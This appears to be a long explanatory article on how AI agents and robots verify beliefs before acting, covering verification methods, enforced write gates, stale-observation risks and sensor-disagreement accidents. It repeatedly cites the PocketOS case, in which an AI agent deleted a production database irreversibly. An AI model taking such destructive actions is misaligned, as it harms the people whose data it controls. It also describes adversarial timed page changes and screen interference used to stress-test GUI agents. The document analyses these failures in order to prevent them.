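3. **Test.** It uses the transcript and new read-only probes to mark each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred.

If the model confirms even one suspicion, the write is blocked and the model drafts a new write. In the alarm task, the model suspected some coworkers had used different words to cancel. It searched for phrases such as "postpone" and "cannot make", found the third email, and disabled all three alarms.

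The model has to write its expectation and its suspicions before it runs any new probes, so it can't adjust them to fit what it finds. EVU lacked this protection because its model wrote its expectation after receiving the reply. Oh and colleagues compare their rule to preregistration, in which scientists record their hypotheses before collecting data.

Seeking contrary evidence can also change how a model interprets something it has already found. Another user asked whether they had returned a crescent wrench in the past two months. ACCORD's second agent found that the user had recently returned a "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench" but approved the answer "no" because the name didn't include "crescent". BlackSwan's model looked up the product in the shop's catalogue to check whether it was a crescent wrench under another name. The catalogue listed it as one, so the model changed the answer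 to "yes".

### How much the direction of the search matters

Oh and colleagues compared the methods on hard AppWorld tasks using Qwen3.5-27B in thinking mode, which lets the model reason at length before answering. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Method | Hard tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58.4% | $0.047 |
| ACCORD, as rerun | 63.5% | $0.130 |
| BlackSwan | 84.7% | $0.447 |

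They had to rebuild ACCORD from its description because its code was not public. Their version scored lower than the 69.8 percent Jiang and colleagues published, but it reached 71.9 percent with three worked examples in the prompt instead of one. BlackSwan's lead over ACCORD is therefore probably closer to 13 points than to 21, which is still large.

Another experiment, this time with thinking mode off, separated two features of BlackSwan. The model looked either for ways the action could be wrong or for conditions that had to hold for the action to be right. It either wrote these down before testing or formed them as it went along.

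| What the model looked for | Written down first | Formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions for the action to be right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults made almost no difference unless the model first wrote down which faults to look for. So an instruction such as "consider how this might be wrong" may achieve little if the model can decide what to doubt while it is already gathering reassuring evidence.

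Even the weakest of these four versions completed 72.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 48 percent for ReAct without thinking. The two features therefore explain only about 9 of the 34 percentage points between ReAct and BlackSwan. The rest presumably comes from what the four versions share, such as making the agent read a command's documentation before using it and match the words of the user's request to the available commands.

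BlackSwan also beat ReAct on hard tasks with each of four other models, while ACCORD did so with only one of them. These were single runs. ACCORD lowered the scores of the two weakest models, so adding a check can make an agent perform worse if the model doing the checking is too weak.

### What the checks cost and what they let through

With Qwen3.5-27B, BlackSwan cost about 9.4 times as much as ReAct. It cost 40 cents more per task and completed 26.3 more tasks per 100, so each additional success cost about $1.52. That is well worth the money if a failed task would take someone ten minutes to fix. With GLM-5.3-Flash, which already completed 77.5 percent of the hard tasks without checks, each additional success cost about $5.40 at the same token prices.

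Much of the overhead comes from blocked proposals. BlackSwan rejected 54.4 percent of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4 percent for ACCORD. Oh and colleagues warn that when a request is truly ambiguous, BlackSwan may raise the same doubt about one draft after another. They suggest treating a recurring doubt as a reason to ask the user.

ACCORD often failed because it checked the wrong applications. In 53.1 percent of its failed tasks, none of its checks read from the application where the error was, compared with 11.3 percent for BlackSwan.

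Both methods also let some doubtful writes through. ACCORD prompts the second agent to approve an action if it can't determine whether the action is correct. BlackSwan runs a write when the only remaining suspicions are ones that no available evidence can settle. It also allows only three redrafts per step, then runs the last one even if the model has just confirmed a problem with it.

Running an action despite an unresolved doubt is reasonable in AppWorld, where mistakes harm nobody and an agent that never acts completes nothing. Railway signals default to stopping when in doubt, and an agent that can delete a real database needs the same default. If it can't settle a doubt about an irreversible write, the program should keep the write blocked and ask a person.

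### Reading back the result

A write that has been allowed to run can still fail or do something unexpected, and a success code, like mkdir's reply, may not show the result. The agent should state the result it expects before the write runs, then check it with a separate read afterwards. BlackSwan's "expect" stage already produces such a statement, but BlackSwan uses it to find suspicions before the write and doesn't automatically compare it with the result.

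Reading back each write doesn't show that the whole task is finished. If the agent in the alarm example had read back the first two alarms, it would have found both disabled while the third was still on. Omissions like this were the most common error for every agent that Oh and colleagues studied. A check on proposed writes can easily miss omissions, because the agent never proposes the missing write.

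BlackSwan checks for omissions when the agent proposes to end the task. The model lists parts of the request that may still be undone, then looks for evidence of these omissions. BlackSwan rejected the proposal to finish in 20.7 percent of the tasks that eventually failed and only 2.9 percent of those that succeeded. ACCORD also checks proposals to finish, but it rejected 1.8 percent of them in failed tasks and 4.1 percent in successful ones, so its rejections gave no useful warning of failure.

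Overall, BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. Oh and colleagues didn't test BlackSwan without the final check, so it isn't clear how much of this improvement the check produced.

For PocketOS, reading back would only have confirmed the loss. Reading back is more useful when the agent can first make a smaller or reversible change. For example, an agent could disconnect a database before deleting it, check whether any application stops working, and reconnect the database if one does.

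### A gate that the model cannot talk its way past

ACCORD and BlackSwan both use a language model to judge the evidence, but ordinary code can decide when the precondition is simple enough. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, built a check of this kind for a simulated bank's customer-service agent. The agent had to verify a customer's identity before making any change. If it proposed a change before then, the program intercepted the command and returned an instruction to verify the customer first.

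They also tested an agent whose program divided the work into phases, such as verification and execution, and was supposed to send the agent back to verification if it reached execution too soon.

| Method, with DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.0091 |
| Check on the agent's phase | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.0155 |
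| Gate on every write | 0% | 49.0% | $0.0224 |

The phase check failed because it relied on the program's own belief about which phase the agent was in. If that belief was wrong, a write could go through without verification. The gate on every write checked only whether verification had succeeded, so it didn't depend on the phase. None of the 467 writes went through before verification succeeded.

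That zero follows from the design, provided the code works and the list of writes is complete. The drop is also small, from about four tasks out of 93. The more useful finding is that the gate didn't measurably reduce the number of tasks completed. The small rise from 46.2 to 49 percent could easily be due to chance.

The cost per task more than doubled, which Lim and colleagues attribute to longer conversations. They ran each task once, with a single model, and gave it exactly the bank documents it needed. An agent that had to search for those documents might handle the gate less well.

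The gate can also fail if its evidence is wrong. It checks that the verification tool has reported success, so if that tool accepted a false identity, the gate would let an impostor's request through.

### Enforcing a check or teaching the agent to make it

The alternative is to have the agent check for itself, through instructions in its prompt or through training. Instructions are easy to add, and in ACCORD's tests they produced most of the gain on hard tasks, but the agent can ignore them. Lim and colleagues gave several models written procedures that included the identity rule. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of tasks with an unauthorised write fell from 41.7 to 15.6 percent, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 25 to 15.6 percent.

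Haiku did better when it had to search for the bank's documents itself. In that setting, the written procedures cut its unauthorised writes from 12.5 to 1 percent, though it completed only about 6 percent of tasks with or without them. Models that already followed the rule did not benefit significantly from the procedures. Lim and colleagues didn't test the gate on Haiku, where it would have had the most violations to prevent.

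Training could teach an agent to check its beliefs without a long prompt or a second agent. Jiang and colleagues propose training the main agent to do the work of ACCORD's second agent, but they haven't tested this. The small models trained to use EVU became better at updating their beliefs but still failed many of their tasks. Training can make a bad deletion less likely, but it can't guarantee that the agent will check before any particular deletion.

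An enforced gate can give that guarantee only for conditions a designer has written as rules. Code can test whether a customer has passed verification, or whether a deletion affects more than a certain number of records. It can't easily test whether the words "Cannot make it" cancel a meeting, so a language model or a person has to judge that.

The methods therefore work best together. Prompting and training reduce the number of bad proposals and the work of rejecting them. A check like BlackSwan's can examine preconditions that depend on the meaning of a request. For writes that nobody could undo, the program should enforce a few strict rules, however confident the agent is.

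In the PocketOS case, a suitable rule would have blocked the deletion of any production database unless it had a recent backup that the deletion wouldn't also erase. Enforcing this rule wouldn't have required working out what the agent was trying to do. The program enforcing it would have had to check for the backup just before the deletion, since a backup that existed an hour earlier might already be gone. The company could also have kept a backup in an account that the agent had no permission to change, which would have protected the data even if the rule had failed.

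## The delay between looking and acting

An agent can check a fact correctly and still act on a false belief if the fact changes before the agent acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. In the classic case, a program checks whether a user may open a file, someone puts a different file under the same name, and the program then uses that name to open the wrong file.

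People using a computer usually avoid the problem because they watch the screen while they move the mouse. A language-model agent typically takes one screenshot, then spends several seconds working out its next step without seeing the screen again.

### How quickly a belief goes stale

Suppose the changes that matter to an action arrive at random, at an average rate of $r$ per second. The chance that none arrives in a very short time $dt$ is $1 - r\,dt$. Multiplying these chances together over $t$ seconds gives $e^{-rt}$, so a belief of age $t$ is stale with probability

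$$1 - e^{-rt}.$$

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured $t$, the time from the screenshot to the resulting click or key press, for an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. How often a relevant change occurs depends on the task, so the table uses an assumed rate of one every 300 seconds.

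| Time between the last look and the action | Chance that one action is based on a stale belief | Chance that at least one of 50 actions is |
|---|---|---|
| 6.51 seconds | 2.1% | 66% |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.03% | 1.7% |

Over 50 actions, the delays between looking and acting total 325 seconds, which is longer than the average time between changes, even though the risk per action looks small. If the agent looks again 0.1 seconds before each action and holds the action when it sees a change, the total falls to 5 seconds.

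The formula can also give a belief an expiry time. In the earlier example with a penalty of 200, a check was worthwhile once the chance of error exceeded about 0.8 percent. If a belief was certainly true when observed, its chance of error reaches that level after 2.4 seconds for a fact that changes every 300 seconds on average, and after about three days for one that changes once a year. The agent therefore needs a different time limit for each kind of fact.

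Real changes are often not random. Web pages change most in the first seconds after they load, as adverts and slow parts of the page arrive, and agents tend to look at them then. Someone trying to mislead the agent can also make a change between its look and its action, in which case the average rate is a poor guide to the risk. The formula can also overestimate the risk, because some changes reverse. If a door switches between open and closed at rate $r$, the chance that it differs from the last observation after time $t$ is $(1 - e^{-2rt})/2$, which never exceeds 50 percent.

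### Pages that change while the agent is planning

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on web pages that change after the agent looks at them but before it clicks. Their benchmark, DynWeb, has nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on real sites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance.

| What changes | Example | Agents that acted on the old page |
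|---|---|---|
| The layout | An advert loads late and takes the place of the item the user wants to buy | 7 of 10 |
| A value | A ticket rises from $500 to $700, and the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Whether a step is still valid | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three avoided the five layout cases but failed the remaining nine.

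These results show that the agents are vulnerable, but they don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary browsing, because the artificial pages were built to change at awkward moments. Some cases are also strict. On Yahoo Finance, the agent had to report Apple's share price, which updates every few seconds, and it failed if the price had changed by the time it answered. A person would sometimes fail this test too. The ticket case is more serious because the agent spends the user's money even though the user's condition no longer holds.

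### Looking again just before the click

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the vulnerable agents, a sample program from OpenAI. While the agent plans, the browser records any elements that appear, disappear, or change their text, size or important attributes. Just before the click, the program reads this record. If it contains any changes, the program cancels the click and alerts the user.

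The agent acted on an outdated page in all 14 cases without the check, and never did so with it in ten runs of each case. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Warning the agent in the prompt that pages can change made no difference, probably because it still received no new observation before it clicked.

However, the test counted a cancelled action as a success. An agent that is too slow to enter a one-time password before it expires will now stop instead of submitting it, but the user still isn't logged in.

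The researchers also didn't measure false alarms, although they acknowledge that harmless changes can trigger the check. Any recorded change cancels the click, even a new advert in a corner of the page. If such changes came an average of every five seconds, only 27 percent of 6.51-second gaps would be free of them, and the agent would need nearly four attempts per click on average. Comparing only what the action depends on would be better, which for a purchase means the item, the price and the button.

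Xu tested a similar check for the whole desktop. In less than 0.1 seconds, it takes a new screenshot and checks whether the area around the click, the rest of the screen, or the list of open windows has changed. It raised no false alarms in 30 undisturbed trials, but 30 trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10 percent. The check cancels an action if more than 0.2 percent of the screen outside the click area has changed. On a full-HD screen, that is a square of about 64 by 64 pixels, so a single animated advert could block every click.

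Xu also tested deliberate interference by other software on the same computer. The check caught all 180 changes that were visible on the screen. It caught almost none of the changes that affected what a button did but not how it looked, because a screenshot shows only the button's appearance.

A second look has to be fast to be useful. Xu estimates that rechecking the screen with a language model would add about five seconds, during which the screen could change again. ACCORD has the same weakness, since its second agent may read several records before approving a write, and the first may be out of date by the time it has read the last. A designer can use the slow check to judge whether the action makes sense, then use ordinary code to confirm that the facts behind that judgment have not changed.

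Even then, some delay remains. In the browser study, about 0.13 seconds passed between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues tried to make a change occur in that interval and succeeded two or three times in 1,000 attempts.

### Putting the condition inside the action

An agent can close the gap if the system that carries out the action also tests the condition, in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Computer processors have an instruction for this called *compare-and-swap*, which writes a new value only if the current value matches an expected one. For example, a booking program that has found one seat left can use this instruction to change the count from 1 to 0 only if the count is still 1. If another customer has taken the seat, the instruction fails and changes nothing.

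Web servers can offer the same protection. A server sends a version label, called an ETag, along with a record. To change the record later, a program sends the label back in an If-Match header, and the server makes the change only if the label still matches. Otherwise, it replies with error 412, "Precondition Failed", and the program has to read the record again. A version label also reveals that somebody changed a value and then changed it back, which a plain compare-and-swap would miss.

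Some everyday actions can carry a condition too. An agent buying shares can place a limit order, which buys only at or below a stated price, so it won't pay more than that if the price rises while it is planning. On Linux, a slash after the destination folder's name makes the command for moving a file fail if the folder doesn't exist.

A conditional action only works if the receiving system supports it and can test the condition itself. A database can't easily make a deletion depend on a backup that another company stores. Browsers don't offer conditional clicks either. Jiang and colleagues propose a browser command that would describe its target and run only if the page still matched that description.

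Another remedy is to lock the resource, as a substation client does when it reserves a breaker. But other clients have to wait while the agent plans, and if the agent crashes, they could wait forever. Designers therefore often make locks expire, so an agent that plans for too long may act after its lock has expired. Locks also work only on systems that enforce them, so an agent can reserve a file but can't stop a share price from moving or a person from walking into a room.

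Selecting a target by identity can prevent an agent from clicking the wrong element after the layout changes. The three agents that passed the layout cases told the browser which element to click, while the others clicked at a position on the screen. If the element moved, the click followed it, and if it disappeared, the click usually failed instead of hitting something else. One agent, Midscene, could read the page's structure but still clicked by position, and it failed the layout cases. Identity doesn't help when the button stays the same and the price beside it changes. The identifier also has to be stable. A file name isn't, because someone can give the name to another file, so a safer program opens the file once and then checks and changes it through the same file handle.

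### Why robots commit to several movements at once

A physical robot has no browser or server to test a condition for it. Many robots now use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A VLA often responds to one observation with a *chunk*, a sequence of movements that the robot carries out before it uses a newer image.

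Chunks help partly because the network is slow. If it takes a tenth of a second to respond and the arm needs a command every fiftieth of a second, a chunk keeps the arm moving between responses. Making fewer decisions also leaves fewer chances for a small error to put the robot in an unfamiliar position, where it is likely to make a larger one. Chunks help with pauses in human demonstrations too. The current image doesn't show how long a pause has lasted, so a policy that receives only that image may never start moving again.

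In 2023, Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced ACT, a method that learns chunks of movements from human demonstrations. In their tests, the average success rate rose from 1 percent with single movements to 44 percent with chunks of 100.

Carrying out movements in chunks makes the robot slower to respond to change. Suppose the network takes 0.1 seconds to produce a chunk of 25 movements, and the robot then carries them out in half a second before starting the next chunk. If someone moves a cup just after the camera takes its picture, the arm can keep heading for the cup's old position for 0.6 seconds. At 20 centimetres per second, it travels 12 centimetres in that time.

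Switching chunks more often reduces this delay but can make the arm jerk. One chunk might go round an obstacle on the left and the next on the right, and changing from one to the other halfway could send the arm straight into it. Kevin Black, Manuel Galliker and Sergey Levine introduced *real-time chunking* in 2025 to address this. The robot computes its next chunk while still carrying out the current one. The network treats the movements the robot will make before the new chunk is ready as fixed, and fills in the rest so that it continues smoothly from them. With this method, a robot could light a match despite delays of around 0.3 seconds.

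The original method needs extra calculation each time. In a follow-up later that year, Black and colleagues removed this step by simulating the delay during training, so the network learns to continue from movements already under way. VLASH, another 2025 method, estimates where the arm will be when the new chunk begins and gives the network that position instead of the current one.

These methods account for the robot's own movement during the delay, but they can't account for a cup that someone moves after the last picture. The robot still needs other checks for that.

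### Judging a movement before it runs

*Towards Agentic Robots*, an October 2026 survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues, sorts robot checks by when they run. Before a movement, a check can accept, reject or rank the options. During the movement, it can stop or adjust the robot. Afterwards, it can use the full record to judge the result and explain a failure.

Pre-VLA and HELM both check movements before the robot makes them. Pre-VLA takes the instruction, the camera images, the robot's position and a proposed chunk of five movements, and estimates the probability that the chunk is valid. If the probability is too low, the VLA proposes another chunk.

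To train it, Sun and colleagues collected about 1.28 million chunks from simulated robots learning by trial and error. They labelled the chunks automatically, using another network's estimate of whether each one improved the robot's prospects, with a penalty if a failure followed soon after. About 95 percent of the chunks were valid.

On separate test data, Pre-VLA let through 2 percent of the invalid chunks and rejected 4.9 percent of the valid ones. If only 5 percent of chunks were invalid, as in the original data, nearly half of its rejections would be false alarms. A false alarm does little harm when the robot can propose another chunk, but doing so takes time.

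Pre-VLA raised average success from 30.8 to 37.6 percent in 40,000 simulated runs. Choosing at random among several proposed chunks brought no consistent improvement, so the gain came from Pre-VLA's evaluation of the chunks, not from the extra attempts.

Most runs still failed, even though Pre-VLA rarely passed an invalid chunk in the first test. In a sample of 60 failed runs, it approved 52 percent of the chunks on average, compared with 84 percent in 60 successful ones. Rejecting a chunk doesn't help if the VLA can't produce a better one. Pre-VLA also can't stop the arm. After the maximum number of attempts, the robot carries out the rejected chunk with the best predicted score.

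Each check takes about 0.18 seconds. Together, the checks and repeated proposals raised the average decision time from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds. The simulator pauses while the networks compute, so this delay did no harm in the tests. In a real kitchen, the observation would be older by the time the robot acted on it.

The verifier in *HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is much faster, taking about 12 milliseconds. It receives the current camera image, the most similar image from earlier in the task, the proposed action and the current subgoal. The researchers trained it on 50,000 steps from simulated runs to predict whether a failure would occur within five steps. If the predicted probability is above 65 percent, the robot tries to return to an earlier recorded state and attempts the subgoal again.

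On tasks with five or six subgoals, HELM raised success from 58.4 to 81.5 percent. Without the verifier it reached 73.1 percent, so the verifier added 8.4 points. HELM's memory and recovery steps account for much of the remaining gain. When the verifier didn't use the earlier image, HELM still reached 79.2 percent, so most of the verifier's benefit didn't depend on that image, although Zeng and colleagues argue that the verifier depends critically on it.

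HELM also missed many failures. Those that the verifier targets, such as impossible grasps and contact with the wrong object, fell by 61 percent, so about four in ten remained. In another test, the researchers moved an object by up to 5 centimetres or changed the gripper's state partway through the task. HELM recovered in 54.2 percent of these runs, compared with 12.3 percent for the original VLA, but still failed in nearly half.

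Neither system was tested on a real robot. HELM's recovery method also relies on the robot being able to undo its last steps, which it can't do after spilling something. A version that instead continued from the current state reached 76.3 percent.

### Watching a movement as it happens

A check during the movement can use observations that didn't exist when the robot chose its action. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this using the VLA's internal activations. They trained a linear probe on successful runs to estimate how much of the task remains. The monitor raises an alarm if this estimate puts the robot too far behind the average schedule.

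The probe takes about 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 550 for a monitor based on a separate vision-language model. It adds almost no delay, but it can update only when the VLA processes a new image.

In simulation, with the alarm set to go off in 5 percent of successful runs, the monitor had caught 19 percent of failures by the halfway point and 64 percent by the end. Some of the late alarms may reflect the run's length more than the probe's output, because any run that lasts longer than average falls behind schedule. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't compare the monitor with a simple timer, which would have shown how much the probe adds.

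The monitor was also tested on a real robot arm, with 20 runs of each of six tasks. Its score was how often it would rate a moment after a failure as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.78 overall but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans into a bowl. A few spilled beans take up very little of the camera image, and the robot can spill them without falling behind schedule. In a separate test, probes trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 for pouring beans, so results for single tasks vary too much to show how well the monitor would detect a spill.

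## What to do when model and sensor disagree

The cart's filter rejected a reading of 2.90 metres because it had predicted 2.50. The prediction could still be wrong, so the cart may be about to tip its load beside the bin.

### Four explanations

Suppose the sensor calculates the cart's position from the distance to a wall at the far end of the track. A reading that puts the cart 40 centimetres too far along has four possible explanations.

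| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is wrong | Dust on the lens shortens the measured distance | The sensor also misreads a distance that someone has measured with a tape |
| The model is wrong | The track slopes, so the cart rolls further than the motion model predicts | Other sensors agree with the reading, and the difference returns after the next move |
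| The world changed | Someone pushed the cart | Other sensors agree with the reading, and predictions fit again once the cart corrects its estimate |
| The reading belongs to a different object | The beam hit a trolley parked in front of the wall | A camera shows the trolley, or a beam at another height still finds the wall |

When a cart's sensor reading disagrees with the position its model predicts, the cart should accept the reading if someone pushed the cart, and ignore it if the sensor's beam hit a trolley. If the disagreement arises because the track slopes, accepting the reading corrects the position estimate only until the next move, so someone also has to change the model to account for the slope.

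Repeating the reading is the easiest test, but it exposes only brief faults. Dust, a trolley and a push would all produce 2.90 a second time. Checking with a different kind of sensor is more useful, even when one explanation starts out much more likely than the others. Suppose, ignoring the other two explanations, that the odds are 10 to 1 that a push moved the cart to 2.90 metres rather than that the range sensor is faulty. A switch on the track then indicates that the cart is at 2.50. If the switch is right 99 percent of the time, this result is 99 times as likely with a faulty range sensor as with a push. The odds become 99 to 10 in favour of a sensor fault, a probability of about 91 percent.

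### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact after its descent. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) by JPL, which managed the mission, concludes that the descent engines probably shut down too early. The review board had little doubt about this cause, but it couldn't rule out others because the lander sent no data on the way down. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists six others that the board considered plausible, including micrometeoroid damage to the heat shield.

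Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. Engineers knew that the sensors could also give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up. The probable sequence was as follows:

1. The legs unfolded, and the jolt set off at least one sensor. The software read the sensors 100 times a second, and after two "touchdown" readings in a row it stored "touchdown" for that leg.
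2. The jolt passed and the sensor went back to "no touchdown", but the stored value stayed the same.
3. When the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres, the software tested the sensors. It would have excluded any sensor that was still signalling touchdown, but this one now read normally and passed.
4. The software then used the stored value and shut down the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

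The test in the third step checked the sensor's current reading, but the shutdown depended on an old one. The next lander's software included one more line of code that would have cleared the old value.

The lander also had good evidence against the touchdown signal. Its radar had just measured 40 metres, and even in free fall the lander would have needed more than two seconds to reach the ground. The software used the radar reading to decide when the leg signals could stop the engines, but it never checked those signals against the reading. Before the landing, a team at JPL had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its tests had reassured the team.

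### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A program called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when this angle was high. The US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022) found that a false reading from one sensor could activate MCAS.

On 28 October 2018, mechanics replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and nobody noticed. The next morning, the aircraft was on the runway in Jakarta as Flight 610, and its left and right sensors already differed by about 21 degrees. As the nose lifted, a stall warning started on the captain's side, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes.

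About five minutes into the flight, with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on his control column. Each time he released the switch, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the false reading was still there. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. About a minute later the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

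A second 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The FAA attributes the stabiliser movements in both accidents to the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor on each aircraft.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and prevents MCAS from using their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On Flight 610, they differed by nearly four times that much before the aircraft left the ground. MCAS can also act only once for each episode of high angle, and it must leave the pilots enough control to raise the nose. The aircraft already had a message to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Boeing has since made the message work on every 737 MAX.

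### Hakuto-R Mission 1

In April 2023, the Hakuto-R lander ran out of fuel above the Moon because its software had rejected a correct altitude reading. ispace (2023), the Japanese company that built the lander, published the sequence of events a month later.

The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres. When it passed over the rim of a crater, the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres, so the measured altitude rose sharply even though the lander had not climbed. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the crater as Atlas and the sensor as a laser rangefinder, which was working correctly.

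The reading differed from the estimated altitude by more than the software allowed, so the software classed it as a sensor fault and blocked the sensor's altitude data from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, and its estimated altitude reached zero when it was still about 5 kilometres up. At that speed, it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. It kept descending until the fuel ran out, then probably fell.

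ispace had added the filter so that a broken sensor couldn't upset the landing, which was a reasonable precaution. But the company changed the landing site after the main design review, and its simulations didn't adequately represent the terrain on the new route. If the model had included the cliff, the software could have predicted the jump.

Even without a map, the lander could have collected evidence after the jump. Readings from a working rangefinder would have kept falling at the rate of the descent, while those from many broken sensors would not have. The software could have kept two estimates for a while, one with the new readings and one without, and compared how well each predicted what came next. The lander's continued descent was also evidence that it had not reached the ground.

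Neither always relying on the sensor nor always relying on the prediction is safe. Hakuto-R used its predicted altitude instead of a correct sensor reading and stopped 5 kilometres too high. MCAS relied on its sensor and pushed two airliners towards the ground. Mars Polar Lander would have kept its engines running if it had relied on its prediction instead of its sensors.

### Sensors that fail independently

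When two sensors disagree, their readings alone may not show which one is wrong. NASA (1966) examined this problem for the Apollo lunar module, which had a primary guidance system and a second one for aborting the landing. NASA considered using the landing radar as outside evidence to identify which system had failed.

With three sensors, the agent can take a vote and accept any answer that at least two of them give. For numerical readings, it can use the middle value, so one wild reading has little effect. Suppose each sensor answers a yes-or-no question and is wrong with probability $p$. If the faults are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

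$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

The first term covers the three ways exactly two sensors can be wrong, and the second covers all three sensors being wrong. With $p = 0.01$, the result is 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent, so voting makes errors more than 30 times rarer than relying on a single sensor.

But one cause can disable several sensors at once. For example, ice could block all the air sensors on an aircraft, or the same software error could affect every altimeter of one type. Engineers call these *common-cause failures*. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that they can defeat the purpose of having backup components. The usual simple model splits each sensor's failures into a fraction $\beta$ that affects all the sensors together and a fraction $1-\beta$ that is independent. The industrial safety company exida uses this model in its reliability formulas.

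If a tenth of the faults are shared, all three sensors fail together with probability $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. Each also fails on its own with probability $q = 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$. The majority is then wrong with probability

$$0.001 + 0.999\left[3q^2(1-q) + q^3\right] \approx 0.00124,$$

which is about 0.12 percent, or four times as often as with independent faults. Shared faults cause roughly four in five of these errors, so adding more sensors of the same kind barely helps.

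| Sensors voting | Wrong majority, independent faults | Wrong majority, a tenth of faults shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Voting among sensors can fail when the same cause affects several of them. After Mars Polar Lander was lost, engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. One leg gave a false touchdown signal long enough to stop the engines in the first test, and two legs did in the second. If the software had stored the signals in the same way but required two legs to agree, it would have prevented the first shutdown but not the second. Requiring agreement could also have delayed the shutdown in a real landing on uneven ground, where one leg touches first. The radar would have been a better check on the leg signals, because unfolding the legs doesn't change the lander's height.

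### What counts as a second sensor for an AI agent

A second model may catch an agent's misreading of a screenshot, but it isn't an independent sensor, because both models depend on the same image. Suppose 1 percent of screenshots are out of date and each model misreads 1 percent of them. An agent with one model is wrong about 2 percent of the time. If it acts only when two models agree, and their misreadings are independent, it is wrong about 1 percent of the time. With ten models it would still be wrong about 1 percent of the time, because they would all read the same outdated screenshots. In practice, a second model probably helps less than this, since models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

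Taking a new screenshot can reveal that the earlier one was outdated. Querying the application's database usually gives better evidence because it also bypasses the screen. The designer still has to find out where each answer comes from, because a web page and a programming interface may both return the same saved copy of a record. If they do, their agreement doesn't confirm that the record is current.

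Two checks can also share an assumption, as ACCORD's two agents did when both searched for the word "cancel".

Some apparent disagreements disappear once the agent works out what each reply refers to. A tool's reply of "success" may reflect only the command, not its result, as the light at Three Mile Island did. For example, a web server's code 202 means that the server has accepted a request but may not have finished it. If an agent asks a server to create a report, receives a 202 and then can't find the report in a listing, both replies may be true. The agent should wait and look again before sending a second request, which might create a duplicate.

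If the report still doesn't appear, the same four explanations apply: the listing tool may be faulty, the agent may be wrong about where the server saves reports, someone may have moved the file, or the listing may cover another folder with the same name. The agent can test the tool by looking for a file that certainly exists in the right folder. If the tool can't find that file either, its results are no evidence that the report is missing. Printing the folder's full path would show whether the agent has listed the wrong folder.

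### Acting while the doubt remains

When the agent can't tell which explanation is right before it has to choose what to do, it should delay acting if waiting does little harm. For example, a cart can stand still, and a database can keep its old records for another hour. But waiting only helps if the fault may clear by itself or the agent uses the time to gather more evidence.

A reversible step can make progress and reveal more about the problem. The cart could move 10 centimetres and check whether the range changes by the same amount. A software agent that isn't sure it has found the right folder could copy the files there instead of moving them, so that the originals are still in place if the folder is wrong.

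The agent can also fall back to a state that is acceptable under every remaining explanation. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, the revised aircraft switches off MCAS and the wider speed-trim system when its sensors disagree. It can fly without either, although the FAA notes that without MCAS the controls feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual manoeuvres. A software agent might similarly give up its permission to make changes and continue with read-only commands. The fallback must not depend on the belief in doubt. Hakuto-R stopped using its rangefinder and relied on its estimated altitude, but the error was in the estimate.

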